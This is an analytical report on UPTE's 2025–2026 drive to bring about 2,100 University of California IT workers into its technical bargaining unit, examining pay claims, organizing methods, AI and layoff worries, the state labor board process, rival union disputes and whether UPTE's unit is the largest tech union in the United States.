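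### The pay comparison

On its recruiting page, UPTE says its members received 45% in raises between 2018 and 2026, against 27% for the average nonunion employee. It also gives the raises for each year:

| Year | UPTE tech workers | Nonunion tech workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6% | 3% |
| 2020 | 6% | 0% |
| 2021 | 3.5% | 3% |
| 2022 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 5% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | at least 8% | 3.2% |
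| 2026 | 7% | at least 4% |
| Simple sum | 44% | 26.5% |
| Compounded | about 53% | about 30% |

UPTE's headline figures are close to what you get by adding the raises together. But each raise applies to a salary that earlier raises have already increased, so they should be multiplied (1.06 × 1.06 × 1.035 and so on). This gives about 53% for UPTE's members and 30% for nonunion staff, a wider gap than UPTE's figures show. If two employees each earned $80,000 in 2018, the UPTE member would earn about $122,700 by the end of 2026 and the nonunion employee about $103,800. The member would earn 18% more, or about 17% more after union dues of 1.3%.

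Most of the gap comes from 2019, 2020, 2025 and 2026. From 2021 through 2024, the union had almost no advantage in raises, and nonunion staff did better in 2023. The result therefore depends heavily on the period chosen.

The yearly figures also leave out nonunion equity raises, which individual campuses give to correct low salaries. UPTE acknowledges this omission. If those raises were common among IT staff, the true gap would be smaller. The nonunion figure for 2026 and the union figure for 2025 are both minimums.

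UPTE's totals for 2025 and 2026 each include a 2% step, which people at the top of their scale receive as a lump sum. Without those two steps, the compounded increase in base pay is about 48%, not 53%. Earlier totals probably include steps too, since UPTE lists 5% for 2024 while the fact-finding panel recorded a general raise of 3%. Not everyone got the raises on time, as the systems administrators' dispute showed.

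Even with these allowances, UPTE's contracts have probably provided larger raises overall than nonunion IT staff received over the eight years. The raises are not retroactive, so new members stand to gain only those still scheduled, with 6% in both 2027 and 2028. UC can still decide what it gives employees without a union.

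## 2025 to May 2026: the organizing campaign

UPTE set out to recruit IT staff in every job title that PERB had not yet added to the TX unit, including titles outside the six groups its petition eventually covered. For example, UPTE's recruiting page quotes Adam Hills-Meyer of UC Santa Cruz, who works in technical project management, a field the petition leaves out.

### Why so many IT workers were outside

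Russell blames UC for the divided workforce. In an interview summarized in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *UPTE on Organizing 2,100 University of California Tech Workers* (2026), Russell says that UC has spent years creating new job titles that move technical work out of the unit, and calls this a subtle form of union avoidance that is easy to sustain if the union is not paying attention. Russell had worked at UC Berkeley for about four years before joining UPTE in 2016, around the time PERB added Russell's title to the unit.

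The history of Career Tracks supports only part of this account. UC did create many new IT titles, but the project itself took nobody out of the unit. A nonunion title can still shrink a unit later if managers use it for new jobs or move people into it. According to the podcast's summary, UC had moved a member of UPTE's executive board into one of the nonunion titles, and that person helped found the campaign. Neither Russell nor Belasco says how many others UC moved into such titles or offers evidence of UC's intentions.

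Belasco's change of title shows what a worker could lose. An employee outside the unit does not get the union's raises or layoff protections and, by UPTE's figures, can pay up to $2,760 a year more in health premiums. Belasco also worried about "another major reorganization" at UCLA.

Russell calls the result a two-tier workforce. The complaint is partly about fairness, because people doing similar work have different rights, and partly about the union's power. A strike by systems administrators puts less pressure on UC if nonunion colleagues can keep the same systems running. UPTE also had a financial interest in growing. If half of the 2,100 workers joined and earned an average of $80,000, dues of 1.3% would bring in about $1.1 million a year. The union says it spends most of its dues on organizing staff.

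### How the organizers reached people

The campaign took more than a year, according to the Daily Bruin, so it began by the spring of 2025. UPTE and UC were still fighting over the contract then and did not settle it until November. The organizers must therefore have started without the terms that later became their main argument.

The campaign began with a series of strikes. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that 98% of voters authorized the February 2025 strike, which was mainly over staffing and pay. Russell told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that tech workers who had not known the union existed learned of it when they saw thousands of people marching. The timing is consistent with this account, but Russell led the strikes and has a reason to credit them. Monthly sign-up figures would be better evidence, but UPTE has not included any in its announcements.

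IT staff were hard to organize because they were scattered. Some were the only person in their job classification in a building, and others worked from home. Organizers went from department to department, contacted colleagues through Zoom, Microsoft Teams, email and social media, and visited remote workers at home. Belasco describes having hundreds of conversations and knocking on "hundreds of physical front doors", often to meet people the organizers knew only from an email thread or chat channel. Through these conversations, staff in different departments learned that they had similar problems.

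The union's accounts differ on how many people did this work. Russell and Goldstein write that hundreds of technical workers reached out to colleagues, while CWA puts the number at dozens. Both could be true if a few dozen people led the effort and many more helped occasionally, but neither account gives a basis for its count. Petcoff, in *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work*, calls the methods "familiar as ever", despite the novelty of organizing tech workers. Apart from the video calls, they resemble those of a traditional union drive.

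The conversations were meant to get signatures. In 2016 UPTE added systems administrators without collecting any proof of support, but the new group was too large for that. It would enlarge the unit by about a third, and if it had exactly 2,100 workers, the union needed at least 1,051 supporters. This requirement helps explain why the campaign took so long and why organizers visited people at home.

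The University of California quotes a card from a campaign to add titles to UPTE's health care unit. Signers support adding their title to the contract and agree to pay a fee equal to dues after resigning from the union. The fee renews each year unless the signer mails the union a letter during a 30-day window. UC also tells employees that they can revoke a card by clearly showing that they no longer want representation. The IT workers' form may have had different terms.

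UPTE used the contract's next raise to create urgency. It promised on its recruiting page that if the tech workers reached a majority before July 2026, "we will win that raise too!" This was an overstatement, because the workers would get the raise only after PERB added their titles. The union explained this in the page's FAQ and advised getting a majority "well before" July. To make joining easier, UPTE also promised not to collect dues until after a new member's first raise.

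### The workplace survey

After the first conversations, the organizers launched a survey. Belasco reports that 65% of respondents said UC was asking them to take on extra work because of staff shortages, and that only 22% felt secure in their positions.

Belasco does not give the number of respondents, the response rate, the dates or the wording of the questions, and the union's announcements don't mention the survey. The percentages therefore describe only the people who answered, who could be a small part of the workforce. If 500 people answered, for example, the 65% would be 325 people, about 15% of a group of 2,100. If the survey offered a neutral answer, some of the other 78% in the second result may have been unsure about their jobs without feeling insecure.

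The union ran the survey during a recruiting drive, which could also have affected the results, because people with complaints had more reason to take part. The sign-up section of the recruiting page is headed "survey for tech workers", and the form is called a "ballot" in the text below. Belasco does not say whether the survey figures come from this form. If they do, most respondents were joining the union when they answered.

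Individual accounts make the finding about workloads believable, though they cannot confirm the percentage. Dewan Alam, a database administrator at UCLA, says on the recruiting page that positions stay unfilled when people leave. Nick Drury, a business systems analyst at UC Davis, says managers expanded the team's duties without notice or training and answered complaints with "just be lucky you have a job". Belasco adds that IT staff worried that UC would fill vacant positions with AI, but does not say how many did.

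### What the workers wanted

UPTE's recruiting page quotes 13 IT workers who wanted representation. Most of them give several reasons:

| Concern | Workers who mention it |
|---|---|
| Pay or the cost of living | 9 |
| Layoffs or job security | 8 |
| Staffing or workload | 5 |
| Health care costs | 4 |
| AI | 0 |

The rest of the page does not mention AI either. It promises guaranteed raises, job security, better benefits, career advancement and protection for remote work. UPTE chose the quotations, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. But the union was trying to persuade IT workers to sign, so it presumably used the arguments it expected to work best.

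UPTE put more emphasis on AI when it addressed the public. In its May announcement, the union said that its fight "increasingly centers on artificial intelligence", and Belasco warned that without union power nothing will ensure that AI is "anything more than a poor cost saving measure". The union presented the campaign as a model for about 480,000 computer and mathematical employees of public institutions across the country, to whom a dispute over AI was more relevant than the price of a UC health plan.

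In the same announcement, Russell also says that management consultants are making recommendations to UC about cutting labor through AI. Such recommendations, if they exist, would be important evidence of UC's plans, but Russell names no consultant, report or project that readers could check.

Much of the press coverage followed the union's emphasis. The San Francisco Chronicle's story, as quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association, opens with AI shaking up the tech sector and fueling mass layoffs. The union's June newsletter also discusses AI and layoffs, but the only IT worker it quotes, a data analyst at UC's digital library, wanted adequate staffing, resources and benefits.

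AI was a real concern among the workers, not one UPTE invented for publicity. Merchant lists AI governance among the campaign's key issues, alongside layoff protections and wages, and reports Belasco's remark that many workers felt a "creeping sense of being left out of decision making" about technology. Workers made similar complaints during the campaign about unexplained new duties, orders to return to the office and reorganizations planned without involving the affected staff. AI may have mattered to these workers largely because they expected management to make decisions about it without them, too.

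Russell's comments in June support this interpretation. Russell told the America's Work Force Union Podcast that UC had not yet introduced AI systematically, and that the aim was to get workers into the union before it did. Russell cited San Jose State University, part of California's other public university system, as a warning. According to an article in The New York Times Magazine, the introduction of AI there had gone badly. The article appeared on June 1, after the petition, so it cannot have persuaded anyone who signed up earlier.

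KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) says that AI and federal immigration enforcement are giving Silicon Valley employees new reasons to unionize. Its first example, a product manager at Google, became active because of the use of Google's technology in Gaza. The testimonials from UC are much more about the terms of the job. Many speakers say they took jobs at a public university for its stability or its mission, then found the stability was gone.

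### Budget pressure at UC

Much of that insecurity comes from UC's finances. Anne Lyttle, an applications programmer at UC Berkeley, says on the recruiting page that "the budget crisis worsens" every year and that the risk of losing one's job is higher than ever. The federal government was already threatening cuts to UC's funding when UPTE held its strike vote in February 2025. By September, UC was citing suspended research grants at UCLA and weak finances at its health centers as reasons not to offer higher raises.

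According to *Liner Note 48. The Faculty’s Budget Fight at UCLA* (2026), a post on a blog about university finances, UCLA's budget was bad by early spring 2025. The post also reports that the administration had shut the faculty's elected senate out of major decisions. Faculty as well as IT staff were therefore complaining that management was ignoring them.

Russell says that mass layoffs at UC San Francisco and UC San Diego also pushed IT workers toward the union. UCLA eliminated 27 IT jobs in June 2026, and its chief information officer attributed the changes to the university's priorities and finances, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA cuts 27 DTS jobs amid budget deficit* (2026).

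Cuts also affected jobs outside technology. *Bargaining Update* (2026), from UC-AFT, the union that represents UC's lecturers, says that a quarter of the teaching faculty in UC Merced's writing program received layoff notices in 2025 and another 10% in spring 2026. The union has filed charges alleging that the campus restructured its budget to make mass layoffs of lecturers inevitable. These are one side's allegations, but they raise the question of whether a deficit forced the cuts or management chose them, which also applies to IT.

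Belasco calls the insecurity "manufactured, not inevitable" and points to UC's large reserves, endowments and new buildings. These show that UC is wealthy, but a campus can have a deficit while the whole system has substantial assets. UC's conduct in 2025 is better evidence for Belasco's argument, because the university said it could not afford higher raises and then agreed to them within two months. UC evidently had some choice, though it may have paid for the raises by cutting elsewhere.

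In March 2026, another group of UC employees, about 2,000 staff in communications, marketing and sales, voted 82% in favor of forming a union with the United Auto Workers. Mission Local's *UCSF workers move to unionize, with potential statewide strike on the way* links their vote to uncertainty at universities caused by the Trump administration's policies. AI could threaten their work too, but they and the IT workers, a group of similar size, turned to unions within about ten weeks of each other, which suggests that conditions at UC mattered at least as much as the tech industry's troubles.

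### Tech layoffs and AI

Those troubles still affected the campaign. Belasco told Merchant that some UC workers had come from private industry and that layoffs there "lent a level of urgency" to organizing. Whatever their cause, layoffs elsewhere make it riskier for a programmer who dislikes a job at UC to leave, and so give the programmer more reason to stay and fight for better terms and job protection.

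Belasco reports that Meta laid off more than 8,000 people in May 2026 "as it deploys AI", and that by late June tech layoffs since the start of the year had passed 148,000 "by some estimates", on track to exceed the total for 2025. Belasco does not name the source of the 148,000 figure or say whether it covers only the United States. Neither figure shows how many people lost their jobs because of AI.

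Employers may lay off staff because AI has taken over their work, or because they expect it to soon. They may also cut payroll to pay for data centers, or use AI as an acceptable explanation for cuts they would have made anyway. In its announcement, UPTE leans toward the last explanation, saying that private employers have blamed AI "to justify workforce reductions". That fits UC better than the Chronicle's statement that AI is fueling mass layoffs. If Russell is right that UC had not yet introduced AI systematically, automation is unlikely to have caused most of the earlier layoffs there.

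An employer can also shrink its staff without layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled and dividing the work among the remaining employees. The staff shortages that UC's IT workers describe fit this pattern, whatever their cause. UPTE's contract protects people who already have jobs, but it offers much less to people UC never hires or to an analyst doing two people's work. If AI reduces IT employment at UC mainly through unfilled vacancies, the union will have to bargain over staffing and workloads as well as layoffs.

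## May 2026: the petition to the state labor board

UPTE collected signatures from a majority of the workers and submitted them to PERB with its petition on May 21, 2026. PERB does not appear to have held an election. In its launch statement, UPTE wrote that the workers "have built majority support", but it also referred to "the vote". That word probably comes from the union's online sign-up form, which UPTE called a "ballot" on its recruiting page.

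A PERB election leaves more of a public record. PERB's *Notice of Election* (2026), for another group of UC employees, lists the eligible job titles and includes a sample ballot. It gives a voting period of February 25 to March 10, which fits the communications staff's vote that March. Voters used an online portal with a personal PIN. As of December 2, the University of California's *Public Notices* page lists that election but none for the IT titles.

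An election also produces a vote count. In September 2025, for example, research and public service professionals at UC voted 3,080 to 612 to join the United Auto Workers (UAW), according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *UC Research and Public Service Professionals Vote to Unionize* (2025). UPTE's announcements contain no such totals.

A majority sign-up is in one respect harder to win than an election, because it needs more than half of everyone in the group, not just of those who vote. The research professionals' 3,080 votes were 83% of those cast but only 43% of a unit of 7,200, so the same number of signatures would have fallen short. But a sign-up isn't secret like an election, so someone with an organizer at the front door may sign from politeness or loyalty to a colleague.

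### 2,100, a majority and 96 percent

The announcement and the press coverage confuse three figures: the approximate size of the group, the majority that signed, and a reported 96% in favor. The San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association, reported that all 2,100 employees voted to join. UPTE has not said how large a majority signed.

The 96% is the most impressive figure and the least informative. The Daily Bruin, citing the Chronicle, reports that about 96% of the workers who participated voted to unionize. It does not say how many participated. In a group of exactly 2,100, the 96% is compatible with anything from a bare majority to near unanimity:

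| Participants | In favor, at 96% | Share of the 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,095 | 1,051 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 1,440 | 69% |
| 2,100 | 2,016 | 96% |

It is also unclear what counted as a vote against, since the form was for joining the union. The other 4% may have filled in the survey without signing, or told an organizer that they weren't interested. Either way, the figure leaves out everyone who ignored the union's messages. The safest reading of the announcement is that more than half of about 2,100 workers signed.

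### Why this petition needed signatures

By UPTE's figures, the TX unit had about 6,300 people before the petition (8,400 minus 2,100). PERB's 10% threshold for a unit of that size is about 630 people. The petition would add 2,100, a third of the unit's existing size.

UPTE could have tried to avoid the requirement by splitting the group, as UC accused it of doing in 2016. Three successive petitions, each of just under 10%, could have added at most 2,083 people, so UPTE would have needed a fourth. The union alludes to this route on its recruiting page, telling IT staff that some tech workers "have won representation before reaching a majority".

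Filing several small petitions at once might not have worked. In 2024, the office of PERB's general counsel added together four petitions that UPTE had filed within about a week and found that they reached 10% of its health care unit. UPTE disputed the numbers. PERB (2025) left the question open in its April order because the petitions failed for another reason. The union might therefore have had to file one petition at a time and wait months for each.

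Collecting signatures first also strengthened UPTE's case, because UC can't easily object, as it did over the systems administrators, that the employees never chose the union.

### From petition to order

Once a union files, PERB notifies UC and specifies the job titles. UC has 20 days from the filing to supply a list of the employees who hold them. For a petition filed on May 21, the list was due around June 10. A PERB agent uses the list to check the proof of support and can give the union up to 10 more days to make up a shortfall. If the proof is still insufficient, PERB must dismiss the petition. UC acknowledges in its FAQ that workers may hear nothing from UC or PERB at this stage.

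UC then decides whether the new titles share a community of interest with those already in the unit. If it thinks they do, it will generally consent and PERB will issue an order adding them, according to UC Irvine's *Union Representation Petitions* (2026). If UC disagrees, PERB may investigate and hold a hearing.

HEERA gives PERB five overlapping criteria for deciding whether a unit is appropriate:

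- the employees' community of interest, including their skills, duties, supervision and history of representation;
- the effect on bargaining, including the effect of dividing one job classification among several units;
- the effect on UC's operations and its service to students and the public;
- the number of employees and classifications in the unit;
- the effect of fragmenting employees into many units.

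UPTE has good arguments on several of these. PERB found in 2017 that systems administrators and the unit's existing members did similar computer work, and adding titles to an existing unit does not create a new one. UC could object that the petition splits job series, because it includes application programmers up to grade 3 but not those above, though PERB accepted the same cutoff for systems administrators.

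HEERA's exclusions for managers, supervisors and confidential employees may remove some people from the count. Employees are confidential only if they must help develop or present management's bargaining positions, or normally need information that contributes significantly to them. A database administrator doesn't meet that test just by being able to open files on UC's bargaining strategy. HEERA also doesn't count people as supervisors if their duties are substantially similar to those of their subordinates.

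A narrow majority is riskier than the announcement suggests, because PERB can also reject part of a petition, and the union may then have to prove its support again among the people who remain. Suppose UPTE had 1,100 signatures in a group of 2,100, and PERB removed 300 instructional designers, 250 of whom had signed. The union would then have 850 signatures in a group of 1,800, or 47%, and would need at least 51 more for a majority.

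PERB may also decide that the employees belong in a different existing unit or a new one. UPTE seems to have prepared for this possibility in its campaign among UC physicians, where the authorization card supports joining the health care contract "or a new bargaining unit as deemed appropriate".

UC tells employees that a petition may take several months or longer. The first decision on the systems administrators' petition came after five months, and UC's challenges lasted another three years. In a case over visiting assistant professors and similar academic staff, UAW filed in April 2023 and PERB issued its order in 2025.

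### A possible overlap between unions

In May, UC spokesperson Heather Hansen said that PERB was reviewing unit placement and a possible overlap between unions, but she named no other union. A few days later, she gave the Daily Bruin nearly the same reply about student services and research professionals, who had joined UAW Local 4811, as Leonhardt (2026) reported in *12,000 employees to bring UC’s largest union to 60,000 workers*. Hansen again mentioned unit placement and overlap, and praised UC's "technical and IT employees", although Leonhardt pointed out that these people are not IT workers. UC seems to have reused a statement, so Hansen's mention of overlap is weak evidence that another union had claimed the titles in UPTE's petition.

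But UAW has organized IT staff elsewhere at UC. On July 28, 2026, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory settled a case with a UAW affiliate and recognized the affiliate as the representative of about 949 employees. About 69 others, all computer systems engineers, went into a separate unit of academic researchers. The lab's *PERB Case No. SF-RR-1059-H (Modified Response to Petition)* (2026) lists job titles including business systems analyst, software developer, systems administrator, web developer, help desk specialist, architect, safety specialist and many kinds of engineer.

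The two unions were probably not seeking to represent the same people. Everyone in the UAW case works at the laboratory, which has its own title codes and ranks business systems analysts from associate to principal, whereas UPTE's petition covers numbered grades. The laboratory also reported that no other union had intervened, so UPTE made no formal rival claim there. Still, UAW now represents business systems analysts at one UC institution while UPTE seeks to represent them at others.

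UC posted notice of an amended version of another UAW petition, SF-RR-1065-H, on November 18, 2026. The listing does not name the job titles involved, so it is unclear whether any are in IT. The petition could still harm UPTE despite its timing, because a later filing can disrupt an earlier one.

### The health educator dispute

Between October 24 and November 1, 2024, UPTE filed four petitions to add health educators, student disability specialists and two other groups to its health care unit, but submitted no proof of support. On November 8, UAW, which had signatures from a majority, asked to represent a new unit of nearly 5,000 student services and advising professionals that included everyone UPTE wanted to add.

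The rival request triggered PERB's requirement of 30% support. UPTE argued that the requirement could not apply to petitions it had filed first. The general counsel's office disagreed and dismissed the petitions on December 17. UPTE appealed, and the office suspended UAW's case while the board considered the appeal. Thousands of advisers and other staff, most of whom UPTE had not tried to add, waited from January to April 2025 because of a dispute over a few titles.

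The board upheld the dismissal on April 9. It reasoned that when two unions want the same employees, the employees' choice of representative should come before the question of which unit fits better. Otherwise, an established union could block a rival with a petition that none of the workers supported.

UPTE filed again the next day, this time seeking to represent 356 health educators, and submitted proof of support from at least 30% of them. On April 18, before PERB had decided the new petition, UC recognized UAW as the representative of the student services unit, on the understanding that PERB might later remove the health educators. The general counsel's office then dismissed UPTE's petition a second time.

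In July, PERB (2025) partly reversed that dismissal and divided the health educator job title between the unions. Some health educators teach patients at medical centers to manage conditions such as diabetes, while others advise students about drinking or sexual health. UAW had argued that none of the employees in dispute worked in health care. The board held UAW to that statement, assigning the educators who serve students to UAW's unit and allowing UPTE to seek to represent those who serve patients.

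The board had divided health educators by whom they served, but UPTE redrew its petition around where they worked. UC pointed out that some health educators at medical centers don't treat patients and some on campuses don't primarily serve students. In late August, PERB (2025) refused UAW's request to reconsider and left these cases to the general counsel's office. Ten months after UPTE's first petition, the two sides still did not know exactly which health educators UPTE could seek to represent.

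The IT petition is less vulnerable because UPTE, with a majority, would easily meet the 30% requirement if UAW claimed some of the same titles. But a rival claim could lead PERB to combine the cases and hear both unions, and signatures do not determine the boundaries between units.

UAW could plausibly dispute the placement of some instructional designers by arguing that they fit the description of its student services unit. That unit includes curriculum planners, and its description extends to people "employed under a different title and performing substantially similar work". There is no sign that UAW has made this argument.

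### Status in December 2026

The petition was probably still pending in November 2026, more than six months after the filing. On its recruiting page that month, UPTE still treated PERB's recognition of the new members as a future event. UPTE appears to have been premature when it called the job titles "newly represented" in its June newsletter.

The recruiting page is imperfect evidence because the union may not have updated all of it. The pay figures had been revised since May, but the page still described the July 2026 raise as upcoming. UC's public notices include no order adding the IT titles, but they don't list orders of that kind for other groups either. The lack of a union announcement is stronger evidence, since UPTE publicized the petition's filing as a historic victory and would very likely have announced PERB's approval.

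### What an order would change

If PERB adds the titles, UPTE will represent the employees and its contract will apply to them from the date of the order. They will not have to ratify the contract or wait for a first one of their own. But some terms will take longer to change, and others will stay the same until UC and the union finish what UC calls accretion bargaining.

| Term | When it changes |
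|---|---|
| Representation and general contract protections | On the date of the order |
| Premiums for Kaiser and Blue & Gold | Within 90 days, according to UPTE |
| Pension formula for people hired after July 2013 | Within 90 days, according to UPTE |
| Position on the salary scale | After bargaining |
| Bonus programs and paid time off | May stay frozen until bargained |

Wages are the least certain item. UPTE tells recruits that they will receive the contract's raises once PERB adds their titles. UC Irvine warns that wages may remain unchanged ("status quo") until accretion bargaining takes place. The University of California's systemwide FAQ says the contract applies immediately but leaves open how some of its terms will apply to the newcomers. The systems administrators waited years for their raises.

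If PERB instead created a new unit, the employees would keep their existing terms until UPTE negotiated a first contract. This was fairly quick for UAW's research professionals, who voted in September 2025 and had a contract by March 2026, after threatening to strike. UPTE presents it as the slow way, "fighting from scratch", but the IT workers have already waited about as long for an order. The comparison leaves out the time UAW spent organizing and getting to an election, but joining an existing contract saves time only if PERB acts reasonably fast.

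Because of the delay, the new group almost certainly missed the contract's 5% raise in July 2026, and a later order will not restore it. UPTE filed only about six weeks before July, and UC had almost three of those weeks just to provide its list of employees.

Nonunion staff also got a raise, so the loss was smaller than it sounds. In May, UPTE's page listed no 2026 raise for them, but by November it listed one of at least 4%. For someone earning $80,000, the difference between a 4% and a 5% raise is $800 a year, less than the roughly $1,090 in annual dues a member would pay after the 5% raise. Health insurance matters more for many people, because an employee on one of the two capped plans could pay up to $230 more each month until PERB acts.

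## Whether it is the largest tech union in the United States

The unions word the claim differently. CWA writes that the new group brings "the total number of IT workers in the bargaining unit to 8,400", and Belasco also counts 8,400 IT employees. UPTE's June newsletter more accurately describes the unit as one of "technical employees", but calls it the "largest-ever" union of tech workers in the country. The San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association, attributed the claim to organizers, and the Daily Bruin attributed it to a union spokesperson, while Merchant stated it as fact.

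These comparisons all use a bargaining unit, not a whole union. UPTE is mainly a union of health care and research staff. The University of California's *Labor negotiations* counts 19,664 people in UPTE's three units, and by UC's figures only about 30% of them are in the TX unit.

### Who the 8,400 are

CWA and Belasco are wrong to call everyone in the unit an IT worker. The TX unit began as a research support unit, and many of its members still do that kind of work. At Santa Cruz, it includes electronic technicians, lab assistants and illustrators as well as computer operators, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Technical Employees (TX)*. The unit also includes animal technicians, and University of California's *UC Last, Best and Final Offer to UPTE* (2025) lists proposed raises for those in San Francisco. UPTE's *Who we are* mentions scene technicians, who work on stage productions and apparently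 belong to the same unit.

The University of California's job categories cannot be used to determine who works in tech. Its list of job series puts television technicians, office machine technicians and statisticians under "Information Technology Services", along with systems administrators. It puts programmer analysts, the old title from which many of today's IT jobs came, under administrative support, in the same group as customer service representatives.

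The unit has grown quickly in the past few years:

| Date | People in the TX unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 4,059 | UC's figures, before the systems administrators joined |
| April 2024 | 4,642 | UC's count |
| During the 2024–25 contract talks | 5,328 | UC's count |
| Undated, UC's highest figure | 5,842 | UC's count |
| May 2026, before the petition | about 6,300 | UPTE's total minus 2,100 |
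| With the petition | about 8,400 | UPTE's total |

Adding 2,100 to UC's highest count gives about 7,900 people, about 500 fewer than UPTE's total. The two sides may have counted on different dates, and PERB may have added more job titles in between. Both numbers are large enough that the difference hardly affects the comparison with other tech unions.

Much of the recent growth probably came from IT. UPTE's *Our union, our raises* lists communication and network technology analysts, audiovisual IT engineers, systems integration engineers and user experience designers among the newly added titles. It also lists acupuncturists and massage therapists, who presumably went into the health care unit. The number of TX employees at the medical centers nearly doubled, from 299 in University of California's *UPTE-represented units at UC* to 591 in UC's later count of 5,842. New hospital IT staff could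 explain that increase, but UC breaks the unit down by location, not job title.

Older figures give a rough estimate of the IT staff. The petition covered 2,100 people, and UC expected to have roughly 500 systems administrators after its reclassification. Together these make 2,600, or 31% of the total. This estimate is low because it leaves out business technology support analysts, network analysts and several smaller groups.

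A higher estimate assumes that all the growth since December 2016, about 4,300 people, came from IT titles, and adds the computer staff already in the unit by then. Some of the growth must have come from other jobs, so a reasonable guess is that IT staff make up around half of the 8,400, though this could easily be wrong by a thousand people.

The total may also be out of date. If the higher grades of business systems analyst and data systems analyst that UPTE now represents joined after May, the 8,400 does not include them.

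### Other unions of tech workers

Merchant names the Times Tech Guild, the union at The New York Times' tech desk, as the previous record holder. It represents about 600 software engineers, designers, data analysts and product managers. The table compares it with UPTE's unit and other well-known examples. The sizes are approximate, and those for private companies date from when the unions formed unless otherwise noted.

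| Union or unit | Size | Legal status | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPTE's TX unit | 6,300, or 8,400 with the petition | Represents the 6,300; petition for the other 2,100 probably still pending in November 2026 | Runs through 2028 |
| Times Tech Guild | 600 | Won a federal election in 2022 | First contract in December 2024 |
| Alphabet Workers Union | 230 at its launch in 2021, later more than 1,000 | No general right to bargain with Google | None covering Google's own staff |
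| Kickstarter United | Under 100 | Won a federal election in 2020 | First contract in 2022 |
| Activision game testers (Microsoft) | 600 | Microsoft recognized the union in 2024 | Separate from the ZeniMax contract |
| ZeniMax game testers (Microsoft) | 300 | Microsoft recognized the union in 2023 | First contract in 2025 |

The Alphabet Workers Union is the hardest to compare. Truthout's *New Google Union Will Help Build Labor Struggle Against Technological Oppression* describes it as a "minority union" open to workers in any job at Google's parent company, including temporary staff and contractors. A minority union signs up members without first proving that most of the workforce wants it, so the employer has no duty to negotiate with it. The Alphabet union's 230 founders did not seek certification from the federal labor board, according to *Alphabet workers union google labor organizing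 silicon valley*. Even at its later size, the union is much smaller than UPTE's unit.

Microsoft has recognized other groups of game workers besides the two in the table, including developers and testers. Together they may have a few thousand members, but they are in separate units. These groups, the Times Tech Guild, the Alphabet Workers Union and UPTE are all part of CWA, so the record announced in 2026 mostly passed from one part of CWA to another.

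The petition very likely extended a lead that UPTE already had, so the record probably did not change hands in 2026. If everyone in the TX unit counts as a tech worker, the unit, which UPTE has represented since 1994, was already several times larger than the Times Tech Guild when the guild won its election. If only IT staff count, UPTE probably still led before the petition, since about 500 systems administrators and a modest number of support analysts would have been enough. The headline "We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America" is therefore misleading about the timing.

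PERB's decision matters more for the figure of 8,400 than for the claim itself. The figure is premature because it includes the 2,100 workers, but even without them UPTE's unit is much larger than any other in the table.

### Larger unions under a wider definition

The claim is harder to support if technical workers outside IT count. UPTE's total includes electronics technicians and lab assistants, so a fair comparison has to include similar workers elsewhere. The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) represents more than 16,000 engineers and technical workers, most of them at Boeing. Some write software. CWA itself has far larger groups of technical workers in the telephone industry. More than 17,000 of its members at AT&T in the Southeast went on strike in 2024, including many technicians who install and repair networks.

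Not every engineers' union is larger. Engineers and Scientists of California Local 20, which represents technical and professional employees at the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, Kaiser Permanente and other companies, has over 6,000 members, according to IFPTE, the national federation to which SPEEA belongs. That is about the size of the TX unit before the petition, but Local 20's members are divided among several employers.

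The most similar contender is Local 1000 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). It represents staff of the State Bar and California state employees in nine bargaining units, which are listed in SEIU Local 1000's *2026 Contract Campaign*. Most of the state's IT staff belong to Unit 1, which covers professional, administrative, financial and staff services. These IT workers number in the thousands and may well outnumber the IT staff in UPTE's unit. They are public employees who do much the same work as the people in UPTE's petition, and their state contract's term ended on June 30, 2026.

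UPTE could fairly answer that Unit 1 is not a tech union, because most of its members are analysts, accountants and other office staff. But if a tech union must consist entirely of tech workers, the TX unit does not qualify either, because it includes lab assistants and animal technicians. The largest tech union would then be a group like the Times Tech Guild or the Activision testers. To claim the title, UPTE needs a definition loose enough to include the TX unit but strict enough to exclude Unit 1.

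Leaving aside engineers' and telephone workers' unions, UPTE probably has the largest American bargaining unit in which IT staff are a major part of the membership. Calling it the largest tech union on that basis is not absurd, and Belasco's qualifier, "to our knowledge," is appropriate. But under any ordinary definition, UPTE does not have 8,400 IT workers or more technical workers than any other union.

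CWA's related claim, that this is the largest organizing campaign in the history of the tech industry, is better supported. It depends only on the 2,100 people in the petition, nearly all of whom have recognizable IT jobs, apart from the instructional designers. The group is more than three times the size of the Times Tech Guild. However, UC is not part of the tech industry in the usual sense, and older organizing drives among engineers could rival this one in size if they count as tech.

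Being the largest tech union is easier because collective bargaining is rare in tech. Belasco puts the rate in the single digits. Nolan's *Google Workers Say the Endless Wait to Unionize Big Tech Is Over* pointed out that when the Alphabet Workers Union launched in 2021, the five most valuable American companies were all in big tech and none had a union.

### Why a public university was easier ground

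At a private company, a union usually collects signatures and petitions the National Labor Relations Board for an election. The employer can dispute who belongs in the unit and campaign against the union, as long as it does not threaten employees or promise them benefits for voting no. If the union wins, it gains only the right to negotiate, with no deadline for a first contract.

The last step, negotiating a first contract, is often the slowest. The Times Tech Guild won its election in March 2022 and got a contract in December 2024, a month after striking during the week of the presidential election. Kickstarter's employees waited more than two years, as did the testers at ZeniMax, although Microsoft had agreed not to oppose their union. The ZeniMax case suggests that a first contract can take years even when the employer doesn't fight recognition.

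IT workers at UC could join UPTE without an election if a majority signed, and the union already had a contract that would cover them once PERB added their titles. An organizer at Google has to describe what a union might win, while UPTE's organizers could point to a scheduled raise and a premium cap that colleagues already had. UPTE had also been adding small groups for a decade, so it did not need to win over the entire IT workforce at once.

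California law also forbids public employers to deter or discourage their employees from joining a union, so UC could not campaign against the union as a private company can. Most of UC's workforce was already unionized, and a university cannot credibly threaten to move its campuses. Tech companies, by contrast, have long tried to keep unions out with generous perks and appeals to Silicon Valley's entrepreneurial spirit, as Merchant writes.

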